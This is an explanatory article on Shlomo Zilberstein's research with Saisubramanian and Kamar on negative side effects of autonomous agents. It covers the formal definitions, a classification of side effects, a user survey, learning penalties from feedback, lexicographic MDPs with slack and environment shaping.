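# Shlomo Zilberstein on avoiding negative side effects of autonomous systems

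## What Zilberstein means by a negative side effect

Shlomo Zilberstein is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he joined the faculty in 1993 and directs the Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab. According to UMass Amherst, he works on methods that let complex systems make decisions under uncertainty, with missing information and limited computing power. Nissan has run one of his decision-making systems in experimental self-driving cars in the United States and Japan. In 2025 he received the ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award for founding the study of decentralized Markov decision processes, where several decision-makers have to act on partial information (UMass Amherst, *CICS’ Shlomo Zilberstein Receives 2025 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award*).

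Since 2020 he has also published on cases where an agent (a robot or program that chooses its own actions) lacks information and has no way of knowing that it does. He uses "negative side effect" to mean an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects and that the agent's model does not include. His main collaborators on this work are Sandhya Saisubramanian, now at Oregon State University, and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research.

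Two articles by the same three people have similar titles. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, defines the problem mathematically and presents methods for dealing with it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar), a survey for *AI Magazine*, classifies side effects and compares the approaches that various research groups have tried.

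### A robot, a box and a rug

The running example in this work is a robot that has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a reward or cost for each action. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) simulated a version of this problem on a 15-by-15 grid in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. A state consists of the robot's two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. Each move takes one unit of time and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise, the robot slides to the right.

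A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. To compare policies, the planner computes the expected total reward from each state onward:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action that the policy π assigns to state s, R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Since every move carries the same penalty, the best policy gets the box to the goal in the fewest expected moves.

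If a rug lies between the box and the goal, the robot pushes the box straight across and dirties the rug, because the state has no entry for the rug and R has no term for dirt. This route is optimal under the robot's model, so a faster computer or a better planning algorithm would not help. It would find the same route.

### The formal definition

The methods article starts with a trajectory ζ, a sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in environment E. The function includes the environment because moves that cause a side effect elsewhere can be harmless on bare floorboards. If there are several kinds of side effect, each has its own N, and the agent may not know any of these functions.

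N is only the probability of the effect, and a separate penalty function measures its severity. Like N, the penalty function takes a trajectory and an environment, but it also takes a parameter, θ, for the user's tolerance. The owner of a worn doormat and the owner of an antique carpet may face the same N but very different penalties. So even a complete physical model of the house would not be enough to determine the penalty, because somebody also has to find out what this user minds. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the user can generally estimate N by watching the deployed agent and the consequences of its behavior. That seems reasonable for a stain on a rug, but it is a more demanding assumption for damage that is slow or hidden.

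The definition covers whole trajectories, but many side effects are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action and are observed immediately. Examples include pushing a box onto a rug and splashing a pedestrian by driving fast through a puddle. A non-Markovian side effect depends on a sequence of actions. For example, a robot's wheels might leave no mark the first time it crosses a carpet but wear a visible track after fifty crossings. There is no sensible way to divide the penalty for that track among the crossings. The team's method for learning from feedback stores one penalty for each state-action pair, so it cannot handle a penalty that does not break down into a sum over such pairs.

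An effect can also look non-Markovian just because the agent's description of the world is too coarse. If the robot registers that it is pushing a box but not what kind of surface it is on, the feedback will seem contradictory, because the same action in what looks like the same situation will sometimes draw a complaint and sometimes not.

The other distinction is whether the agent could have done its job without causing the harm. A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy achieves the agent's primary objective (the only one its original model describes) and has N equal to zero on every trajectory it can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable. For example, crossing a rug is avoidable if there is a way around it, but unavoidable if the rug covers the whole floor.

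The definition counts a side effect as avoidable no matter how long a detour is needed to avoid it. If the route around the rug takes ten times as long, the dirt is still avoidable, though many owners would prefer a dirty rug to the delay. The methods article limits such detours with slack, a cap on how much task performance the agent may give up. Whether an effect is avoidable also depends on which actions the model contains. In the survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the effects of driving through puddles unavoidable when every road to the destination has puddles. In the methods article, the simulated car can always slow down, so they report that their driving problems contain no unavoidable side effects.

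### Why designers cannot list them all in advance

Designers should anticipate any single problem like the rug, but there are too many such problems to list them all. The survey gives three reasons why an agent usually starts out without knowing about them.

Side effects are inherently hard to identify beforehand. Researchers have long called parts of this difficulty the qualification problem (nobody can write down every condition an action depends on) and the ramification problem (nobody can write down every indirect consequence). Training in a simulator does not avoid this difficulty, because the people who build simulators also leave things out.

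Manufacturers also sell the same machine into many settings, some unlike anything in testing. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, apparently detecting it as dust. The design had been harmless elsewhere, and as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, the problem emerged only after the product was deployed in Asia.

The last reason is that many side effects are violations of someone's preferences, which differ between individuals and cultures. I may mind a scuffed wall that wouldn't bother my neighbor, and no designer can know in advance who will buy the robot.

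This is also how the survey separates side effects from value alignment, the problem of an agent whose objective does not match human values. Misaligned systems are more likely to have side effects, but an agent with an acceptable objective can have them too. The survey's example is a self-driving car in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, which stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The objective was acceptable, but the car's model did not include the fact that it could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. Its developers later added that. The example is slightly awkward, because a car that cannot get past a gull is failing at its task, not causing harm while doing it. The rug illustrates the distinction better, because the objective there is fine and the model is missing a fact.

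### What the methods are for

Zilberstein explicitly limits his methods to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, whereas much writing about AI side effects concerns catastrophes. The effects also must not prevent the agent from completing its assigned task. The methods article assumes that they are deterministic, meaning that certain actions in certain states always cause them.

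The first restriction exists because the methods put the assigned task first and reduce side effects only as far as that task allows. This priority is reasonable when the side effect is a dirty rug but not when it is an injured person, so the survey calls the approach unsuitable for safety-critical consequences. Those call for redesigning the model and evaluating it extensively before the system goes back into service, and possibly for withdrawing the system in the meantime. A self-driving car's failure to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical. Splashing pedestrians probably is not, particularly if the splashing can be reduced while the car stays in use.

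Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to require suspending the service. They also argue that designers already test carefully for catastrophic failures, while milder effects occur more often and get overlooked. The conjecture is plausible, but they do not count cases to support it.

### A classification and a collection of cases

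The survey sorts side effects by seven properties. The examples below come from the survey, except the last, which is the running example again.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing a pedestrian; missing a worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall that someone can repaint; a broken vase |
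| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Puddles on one road; puddles on every road to the destination |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirtying a rug, which is common only where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A slipping robot that scratches the wall 20 percent of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A scratch that the robot's sensors may or may not pick up |
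| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A dirty rug, which does not stop the box from arriving |

Even when a side effect is observable, such as a scratch the robot has made, the robot may have no information that it is bad. If a person supplies that judgment, it can be enough for the robot to detect the conditions that led to the scratch. A robot that must make the judgment alone needs a great deal of general knowledge about what people care about.

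The classification is most useful for showing where research is lacking. The survey compares ten approaches from several groups. Eight assume that side effects are deterministic, and the other two make no assumption either way. None was built specifically for probabilistic side effects, such as the 20 percent chance of a scratch. The survey classifies the learning method that Zilberstein and his colleagues published in 2020 as addressing side effects that are frequent, deterministic, irreversible and not safety-critical, and that do not interfere with the task. Unlike methods that only work when a harmless policy exists, it applies whether or not the side effects can be avoided.

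The three researchers also set up a public repository of side effects in deployed systems. According to Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, the entries come from news articles and published research, and each records the setting, side effect, place and date. The researchers say they hope real cases will show which assumptions are valid and provide better tests than simple grid worlds. One entry concerns a Roomba that chips paint. Another, from January 2017, involves an Amazon Echo whose other functions kept working normally.

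Some entries fit the definition less well than others. Oregon State University also lists an incident from November 2020 in which Facebook's updated moderation software blocked advertisements from many small businesses as inappropriate. Deciding which advertisements are inappropriate is the software's task, so this looks more like a failure at that task than a side effect of it. The repository also can't be used to estimate how common side effects are, because it is assembled from news stories, and minor damage such as a vacuum cleaner scuffing a skirting board rarely makes the news.

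### What users say they would accept

All of this rests on the assumptions that people mind these milder effects, would tolerate some of them, and would help reduce them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Roberts tested these assumptions in a survey they presented in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and first asked about their familiarity with AI and their English. They then invited 300 of them, all over the age of 30, because they considered older participants less likely to game a survey. After they excluded incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, 180 valid responses remained for each scenario, according to Saisubramanian and Zilberstein. The slides for Saisubramanian's 2021 talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, give the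 number as 183.

One scenario was a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was a self-driving car that drives fast over potholes, giving a bumpy ride, and brakes so hard at stop signs that passengers feel a jerk. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report these figures:

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% (potholes), 57.22% (hard braking) |
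| Mean tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust is unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the effect persists | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would help by making a modification | 74.45% | 92.5% |

The clearest result is that tolerance fell by thirty percentage points between potholes and hard braking, a more unpleasant effect, even though the car and the respondents were the same. That fits a definition in which the penalty depends on the user as well as on the event.

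The trust figures support the research program better than the tolerance figures do. At least a third of respondents said their trust might decline if the effect was not reduced over time, which is an argument for systems that can improve after they are sold. Taken alone, the finding that three quarters would tolerate a wet wall might suggest leaving the robot as it is.

The figures on helping need more care. For the robot, the modification was a protective sheet over the surface. Of the people willing to install one, 64.39 percent would pay $10 for it, or just under half of the whole sample. For the car, it was a $50 sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62.04 percent were willing to buy it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein count both as environment shaping, their term for small changes to an agent's surroundings, though a sensor that slows the car is closer to an upgrade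 of the car. The 92.5 percent may mostly reflect that people like a smoother ride and don't mind adding a device.

The survey asked people about imagined machines. No participant had to lay a sheet, pay for a sensor or live with a robot that repeatedly sprayed the wall, and people may well be less patient or less helpful in practice. The survey is decent evidence that users don't find the idea absurd, but weak evidence of what they would do.

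Saisubramanian reports that the respondents were also generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, in exchange for fewer side effects. They were more willing to do so for the car than for the household robot. The explanation offered is that human drivers already take longer routes to avoid bumpy roads.

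## Learning from feedback and trading off task performance

A robot whose model leaves out the rug can only learn about the dirt from outside that model. Saisubramanian and colleagues address this in three steps. The agent first collects feedback about which of its actions do harm, either from a person or by trying things out. It then fits a penalty function to the feedback to predict the harm of actions it has no feedback on. Finally, it plans again, giving the assigned task priority over reducing side effects.

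To learn the penalty function, the agent trains a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts a penalty from a few features of the state, such as whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on. If the owner complains about three squares of the rug, the forest can predict the same penalty for the rest of it. The agent keeps its original states, actions, transition probabilities and task reward, and adds the predicted penalty as a second reward function.

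### What the agent learns from each kind of feedback

Ideally, a person would give the agent the exact penalty for each action it asks about, but few people could. An owner knows that dirt on the rug is bad but probably couldn't say that it deserves a penalty of five units. Most other kinds of human feedback therefore only require the person to judge whether an action is acceptable. The agent records a penalty of zero for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty for the others. Saisubramanian and colleagues set this fixed penalty to the largest penalty in the problem.

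| Feedback | What the agent receives | Main weakness or bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen pairs of state and action | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A yes or no for random pairs, with a no for every side effect | The agent can't tell a mild effect from a severe one |
| Lenient approval | A yes or no for random pairs, with a no only for severe effects | The agent never learns about mild effects |
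| Corrections | A person watches, stops the agent at a bad action and names an acceptable one | Someone has to watch all the time, and the agent treats every other action in that state as harmful |
| Demonstrations | Complete runs of the task by a person | The agent treats every departure from its own plan as a sign of harm, and learns nothing about states the person did not visit |
| Exploration | The penalty for each action the agent tries | Trying things out can be unsafe, and the data cluster around the agent's usual route |

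Corrections and demonstrations mislead the agent whenever several actions are acceptable. For example, if a robot plans to push a box around the right side of a table and its owner, out of habit, pushes it around the left, the robot concludes that going right does damage.

An exploring agent takes a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise follows its original policy. All three settings produced data from much the same narrow region, but this did little harm, because the agent needs to know about the states near its usual route. Where the agent explores is a bigger problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest a simulator for settings like driving, where real experiments would be dangerous. But a designer who can program a penalty for dirty rugs into a simulator already knows about the rugs, and the method is meant for effects that designers did not foresee.

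### What the experiments found

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, each with five layouts of a 15-by-15 grid. In the box-pushing problem, the penalty is 10 for pushing the box over one type of surface, 5 for another, and 0 elsewhere. In the driving problem, a fast move has a cost of 1 and a slow move has a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle adds a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. The researchers allowed up to 7,000 queries and averaged their results over 100 trials of planning and execution. They compared the method with an agent that knew all the penalties from the start and one that never learned about them.

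Corrections needed few samples because each one gives the agent an acceptable action for a state it visits. Random queries and strict approval reduced side effects substantially with 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it left out mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but often fell short even with a larger budget, partly because the person's route sometimes exceeded the agent's slack, so the agent could not follow it.

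These results are less impressive than the size of the grids suggests. In the driving problem, the forest's inputs are speed, puddle and pedestrian, which give at most eight combinations. The box-pushing problem has about six. So few combinations are easy to learn, and 7,000 questions about a rug is far more than any owner would answer.

The researchers had also put the relevant features into the agent's state. When they removed the surface type from the box-pushing problem, and the puddles and pedestrians from the driving problem, learning suffered under every type of feedback. This is a serious limitation, because someone designing a model for moving boxes has no reason to include the surface type. In an earlier short version of the work, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) explicitly assume that side effects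 correlate with features the agent already has. If a designer forgot that pushing boxes over rugs is bad, the method can correct the omission only if the agent's state includes the rugs.

### Why they rank the objectives instead of weighting them

Once the agent has a penalty function, Saisubramanian and colleagues use a lexicographic MDP to plan with it. The simplest alternative would be to maximize the task reward minus some multiple of the penalty. A lexicographic MDP instead ranks several reward functions by priority. The planner optimizes the most important one, then uses whatever freedom remains to optimize the next. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) developed this model for semi-autonomous cars in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*.

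A strict ranking leaves very little freedom, because the lower objective only breaks ties. Wray and colleagues therefore added slack, written δ. In their driving example, the planner could give up ten seconds of expected travel time in order to use roads where the car could drive itself. For side effects, the problem becomes:

minimize the expected side-effect penalty, subject to V₁*(s₀) − V₁(s₀) ≤ δ

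Here s₀ is the starting state, V₁* is the maximum expected reward for the assigned task, and V₁ is the expected reward for that task under the policy in question.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons for preferring this to weights. They are interested in settings where the task comes first. The two objectives may also have different units, such as seconds and the cost of cleaning a rug, so a weight would have to convert one into the other. Weights take a lot of tuning and may not guarantee anything about the task, whereas slack sets a limit on the task's loss in the task's own units. An owner can understand a limit like "up to two minutes slower". Keeping the reward functions separate also prevents a badly learned penalty from corrupting the part of the model that describes the task.

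There are also mathematical arguments for ranking, but they give limited support to its use here. Wray and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can miss the best policy of a lexicographic MDP. Their proof uses an example with opposite rankings in different parts of the state space, while the side-effect method uses the same ranking everywhere.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, ask more generally when a single reward number cannot represent someone's preferences. One number is enough only if the preferences are continuous, meaning that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Continuity fails if C is so bad that any chance of it is unacceptable. The planner then needs two numbers. It compares options by their probability of avoiding C, and uses ordinary reward only when those probabilities are equal.

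A dirty rug is different, because most owners would accept a small chance of dirt to save an hour, and a small delay to save the rug. Shakerinava and colleagues write that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where people cannot trade the objectives off, but slack exists to permit a trade. The good reasons for ranking the objectives here are the practical ones about units, tuning and limits on the loss.

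### Finding the smallest slack that works

Someone still has to choose δ. If it is too small, the agent has no room to avoid the harm, and if it is too large, the agent may neglect its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues compute the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether:

1. Solve the original problem and record the expected reward for the task from the starting state.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
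3. Solve the problem again with the remaining actions.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two expected rewards as δ. If no solution remains, set δ to infinity, which means that the side effect is unavoidable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step costs one unit, the route over the rug takes 10 steps, and the detour takes 12. The planner uses a discount factor γ of 0.95, so each step counts for 5 percent less than the one before. A route of n steps then costs (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05, which is 8.03 for the direct route and 9.19 for the detour. The difference before rounding is 1.17, so δ = 1.17.

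The agent can run the algorithm only after it has learned which actions have harmful side effects. The slack the algorithm computes may also be more than the user will tolerate, in which case the user sets a lower limit. Even a tolerable slack can be a poor trade, because the algorithm doesn't compare what the agent gives up with what it gains. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where an agent has to give up half of its expected task reward to eliminate side effects, but could have given up only a quarter and incurred a penalty of three. Many users would prefer to keep the extra quarter. A weighted sum would at least include that comparison, but the result would depend on how well someone had chosen the weight.

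In the experiments, the researchers varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the computed value. The side-effect penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while task performance barely changed.

### A flaw in the original solution method

Slack is a limit on the total expected loss from the starting state. The algorithm that Wray and colleagues published in 2015 enforces it one state at a time instead. In each state, the planner keeps only those actions whose expected reward is within η of the best action's, where

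η = (1 − γ)δ

With this formula, the total loss can never exceed the slack δ. Even if the agent loses the maximum η at every step, its discounted losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

Most detours don't work like that. In the rug example, η is 0.05 × 1.17, or about 0.06. The robot loses the whole 1.17 in one decision, when it turns off the direct route, and loses nothing afterward. Since 1.17 is far more than 0.06, the planner forbids the turn, and the robot still pushes the box over the rug even though the harmless detour fits the slack exactly. Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the bound in practice, but a larger η brings back the risk that several losses will add up to more than δ.

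In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein wrote that the state-by-state method restricts actions too much and that its policies can be arbitrarily worse than optimal. They credit this result to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein's *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, which appeared in 2015, the same year as the original algorithm.

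Pineda and colleagues also found the fix, which is to treat slack as a budget for the whole task. The planner first finds the lowest expected cost of the task and adds δ to get the budget. It then picks the policy with the smallest side effects among those whose expected total cost is within the budget. In the rug example, the budget and the cost of the detour are both 9.19, so the robot may take the detour.

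They solved these constrained problems with linear programming over every state, which is slow for large problems. Miura and colleagues replaced linear programming with a search that starts at the initial state and expands only the states that look relevant. On one simulated racetrack with a small slack, the search reduced planning time from 362 seconds to 23 and the number of states from 74,636 to 3,766. On another track, the basic version of their search was several times slower than linear programming because its estimates of the remaining cost were too poor to guide it.

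When the slack is a budget for the whole journey, the best policy may have to be random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two routes to a goal. The first has a cost of 0 on the main objective and 1 on the secondary objective, and the second has these costs reversed. With a slack of 0.3, a policy that always takes the same route must take the first, because the second would exceed the slack. A policy that takes the second route 30 percent of the time uses all of the slack and lowers the expected secondary cost from 1 to 0.7.

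The need for randomness comes from the slack, since Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict lexicographic problems, which have no slack, always have an optimal policy without randomness when there is discounting. An owner might find it strange that the robot spares the rug on some days and not on others. Any single trip can also lose more than the slack, which limits only the average loss. Miura and colleagues agree that a policy without randomness may be better where people need to understand it, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems.

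It is unclear whether the flaw affects the feedback experiments. Saisubramanian and colleagues quote the formula for η when they explain lexicographic MDPs, but they solved their problems with a lexicographic variant of LAO*, a search algorithm Zilberstein helped invent, and they don't say how that variant applies slack. There is some evidence that it was less strict than the formula. Slowing down for a puddle immediately adds one unit to the simulated car's cost. The slacks were typically within 15 percent of the task's expected cost, which would put η well below one on a grid of this size. Under the strict rule, the car could hardly ever have slowed down, so more slack should have made little difference, but the penalties tended to fall as the slack grew.

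### Penalizing impact instead of asking people

Some researchers avoid the need for feedback by having the agent keep its overall impact small. Relative reachability penalizes actions that leave the agent less able to reach other states than it would be in some baseline situation. Breaking a vase is an example, since no later action can restore it. Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its penalty as

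penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here Qᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after an action, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent rescales this penalty and subtracts a multiple of it from its task reward.

Impact penalties don't require anyone to notice the damage or complain about it. But a designer has to choose the baseline and the measure of impact, and the agent has to know enough about its environment to predict what it will still be able to do. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that the agent's behavior is sensitive to these choices, and that a penalty on change may discourage good side effects as well as bad ones. Their own method can distinguish the two because it asks people, but it needs those people to be available and to give correct answers. Impact penalties don't solve the problem of missing features either, since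 a robot that can't represent the dirt won't detect any loss of reachable states.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their approach with relative reachability, but they had to modify relative reachability because its assumptions did not hold in their setting. They gave it a side-effect model learned from random queries and combined that with the task reward using a fixed weight. The modified version did poorly at every budget, though with a perfect model of the side effects it sometimes came close to the fully informed agent. The comparison is closer to a test of weighting against ranking than a test of relative reachability as originally intended.

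Later work by Overman and Bayati brings the two approaches closer together. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty's weight after each observed outcome until the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below the user's target.

### What if the side effect is dangerous?

The obvious objection to ranking the task first is that the planner will allow an injury, no matter how large the penalty, if avoiding it would reduce task performance by more than the slack allows.

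Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude such effects from the method's scope, but they also reply that the order may have to change for them, so that the agent minimizes harm before it optimizes the task. Shakerinava and colleagues use this order, with safety first and reward second. The mathematics works equally well in either order, so the objection applies to ranking the task first, not to ranking in general.

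Saisubramanian's group has since let the order of objectives vary with context. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) describe a car that puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area. Their planner still uses the 2015 algorithm to compute a separate policy for each context, then combines the policies. Because the combined policies can send the car in circles, the planner checks that the car can reach its destination from every state, and revises the policies of less important contexts if it can't.

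Changing the order of objectives only helps with dangers that somebody has already identified. Rustagi and colleagues' car can put pedestrians first because pedestrian safety is one of its objectives. A negative side effect is by definition missing from the model, so when the agent first causes one, nobody has told it how serious the effect is. The agent will keep putting its task first until someone notices and reports the harm.

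## Side effects that one agent cannot learn to avoid

Learning from feedback fails when the robot's state representation doesn't include the rug, when the rug covers the whole floor, or when the harm depends on a sequence of actions. It also fails when several agents cause harm only in combination, because each agent learns only about its own actions. Zilberstein and his collaborators have tried changing the agent's surroundings, adding a memory to the planner, and making groups of agents coordinate.

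### Changing the room instead of the robot

If the owner rolls up the rug, it doesn't matter that the robot can't represent it. Changing the robot's surroundings in this way is called environment shaping. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that companies already change buildings to help robots do their tasks. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare and repositioned air conditioning units to blow to the side. The two researchers want to use such changes to reduce side effects instead.

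The method involves an actor, which is the agent with its original model, and a designer, usually the user, who can change the surroundings. They share a file that describes the environment, such as a map, and work in a loop:

1. The actor computes the best policy for its assigned task and gives the designer some sample trajectories, each a complete run from start to goal.
2. The designer reconstructs the policy from these runs and estimates the side-effect penalty. If the penalty is tolerable, the loop ends.
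3. Otherwise, the designer picks the change with the highest utility and updates the map. If the best option is to change nothing, the loop ends.
4. The actor plans again on the new map. If it can no longer reach its goal within its slack, the designer rejects the change. The loop then returns to step 2 with the changes that are left.

The designer tests each change against the original environment, not on top of earlier changes, and keeps the version with the lowest penalty. The utility of a change ω, given the actor's policy π, is

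U(ω) = (penalty of π now − penalty of π after ω) − cost of ω

In the box-pushing experiments, knocking over a vase has a penalty of 5, and moving it reduces utility by 1. If the robot hits the vase on every run, moving it has a net utility of 5 − 1 = 4. If the vase stands beside the route and the robot hits it only when it slips, with probability 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5. Moving the vase then has a net utility of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the designer leaves it in place. The designer may instead spread the reduction of 1 over ten runs, which makes it 0.1 per run. Moving the vase then has a net utility of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per run and is worth doing.

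The formula requires the cost of a change and the penalty to have the same units. One reason for ranking objectives instead of weighting them was to avoid converting them to common units. The conversion is less of a problem here because the owner bears both the effort of moving a vase and the loss of a vase, and can compare them.

The formula also assumes that the actor's policy stays the same after the change, which may be false. A robot that finds its usual path blocked may take another one past a second vase, so the actor has to plan again before the designer accepts any change.

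### What shaping guarantees

Saisubramanian and colleagues call shaping admissible if the actor can still complete its task within its slack and the side effects are no worse than before. Shaping is proper if it also brings the penalty within the designer's tolerance. It is robust if the penalty stays within that tolerance under every policy the actor's slack allows.

The algorithm guarantees admissible shaping, because it rejects changes that disrupt the task and keeps the best environment it has found, which may be the original one. This is a weak guarantee, since doing nothing would also satisfy it. The proof in the 2021 paper also assumes that the designer knows the actor's exact policy, whereas a real designer has to infer it from a few runs. The algorithm can't guarantee proper shaping, because there may be no change that reduces the penalty enough, or the only one that does may have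 drawbacks that outweigh the reduction.

Some changes to the environment don't affect the actor's policy because the designer alters only features that the policy doesn't depend on. A robot whose model doesn't include the rug plans the same route whether or not the rug is there, so the owner can remove the rug without any risk to the task, even with zero slack. The missing feature makes shaping easier, although it also prevents the robot from learning to avoid the rug through feedback.

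Removing the rug or covering it with a protective sheet is also robust, because the box can't touch the rug on any route. Moving the rug off the robot's usual path may not be robust, since a robot with some slack might take a path that crosses the new spot. The user may struggle to predict which changes will leave the policy unchanged, because that depends on the details of the agent's model.

### How well shaping worked

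In the box-pushing test, the designer could choose from 24 possible changes, and both the slack and the tolerance for side effects were zero. After observing at most five trajectories, the designer found a change that avoided the side effects without altering the policy, even when they were unavoidable in the original room.

The researchers also tried limiting the designer to three changes. To choose them, the algorithm looks for pairs of changes that would produce similar rooms and discards the more expensive one. This roughly halved the number of changes the designer had to evaluate, but it saved only a few evaluations because the full search never evaluated more than six of the 24 changes before it stopped.

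Learning from feedback failed in the same test, but the setup put it at a disadvantage. The robot's state left out the relevant features, and with zero slack the robot had to ignore any feedback that called for a longer route.

In the driving test, a car incurred a penalty of 2 or 5 for moving fast over a pothole, depending on the pothole's depth. The car was allowed 25 percent slack because it could avoid the bumps only by slowing down or taking a detour. When the designer could try every change, ten trajectories were enough to avoid the side effects. With a limit of four changes, the designer reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

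Saisubramanian and Zilberstein extended the driving test to 10 to 300 identical cars with one designer. The designer adds up the reduction in penalty across the cars. Shaping reduced side effects substantially as the number of cars grew. Feedback sometimes did about as well when there were few cars, but someone would have had to watch each car.

They suggest that lowering the speed limit may be best on a quiet road and filling the potholes best on a busy one. Their formula doesn't quite produce this result. In the experiments, filling a pothole costs 2 and lowering the limit costs 0.5 per pothole. If both remove the same penalty, lowering the limit has the higher utility no matter how many cars use the road. Filling is better only if slower driving would exceed some car's slack.

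Shaping is demanding for the user, though most people in the 2021 survey said they would make such changes. The user has to supervise the agent, predict its behavior from sample runs, and have the authority and skill to change the surroundings. Somebody also has to list the possible changes. A permanent change may interfere with the agent's other tasks or with other agents, and the algorithm doesn't check for this. For example, moving a vase into a corner could put it in the vacuum cleaner's path. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent repeats a single task.

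### Harm that builds up over a trip

Some harm depends on a sequence of actions. A passenger might not mind if a self-driving car speeds through one puddle, but object if it does so for much of the trip. The car's state contains its position and speed but not its history, so it can't tell the two trips apart. Shaping can also reduce this kind of harm, because the designer judges whole runs, but a passenger can't drain the puddles on a public road.

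A programmer could add a puddle counter to the state, but would have to know in advance what to count. The larger state could also make the original task too hard to plan. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, including Zilberstein, instead add a small learned memory in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023).

A finite state controller is always in one of a fixed number of nodes. After each step of the trip, it moves to another node or stays where it is, depending on whether there is a puddle, whether pedestrians are nearby, whether the car is going fast, and whether the car has reached its goal. The current node roughly summarizes the trip so far. When the trip ends, the controller predicts whether the trip as a whole had no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

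The controller learns from complete trips, each with one of these three labels. Because nobody specifies which node it should be in at each step, the researchers use expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between estimating the hidden nodes and adjusting the controller to fit the labels better.

The planner then treats each combination of a state s and a node u as a single state. The probability of moving to a new combination is

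P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) × C(u′ | u, σ)

where T is the original transition probability, σ is the set of features the controller observes in that step, and C is the probability that the controller moves to node u′. A car at a given corner can now choose one speed after a dry trip and another after a series of splashes.

The planner maximizes the task reward while keeping the total loss in task performance within the slack and the expected frequency of each kind of side effect at or below a threshold the user sets. Unlike the feedback method, which returns the least harmful policy it can find within the slack, this planner returns no policy if it can't meet the thresholds.

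Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 15-by-15 grids with both thresholds at zero:

| | Box-pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Mild side effect | 1 to 25% of the rug is dirty | The car speeds through puddles, with nobody nearby, for over 25% of its route |
| Severe side effect | Over 25% of the rug is dirty | The car speeds through a puddle near pedestrians |
| Trips used for training | 75 | 300 |
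| Nodes in the controller | 8 | 7 |
| Accuracy on new trips | 91.4% | 89.28% |
| Runs with a severe effect, original policy | 95% | 100% |
| Runs with any side effect, new method | None with 20% or 25% slack; no solution with 15% | None with 15%, 20% or 25% slack |

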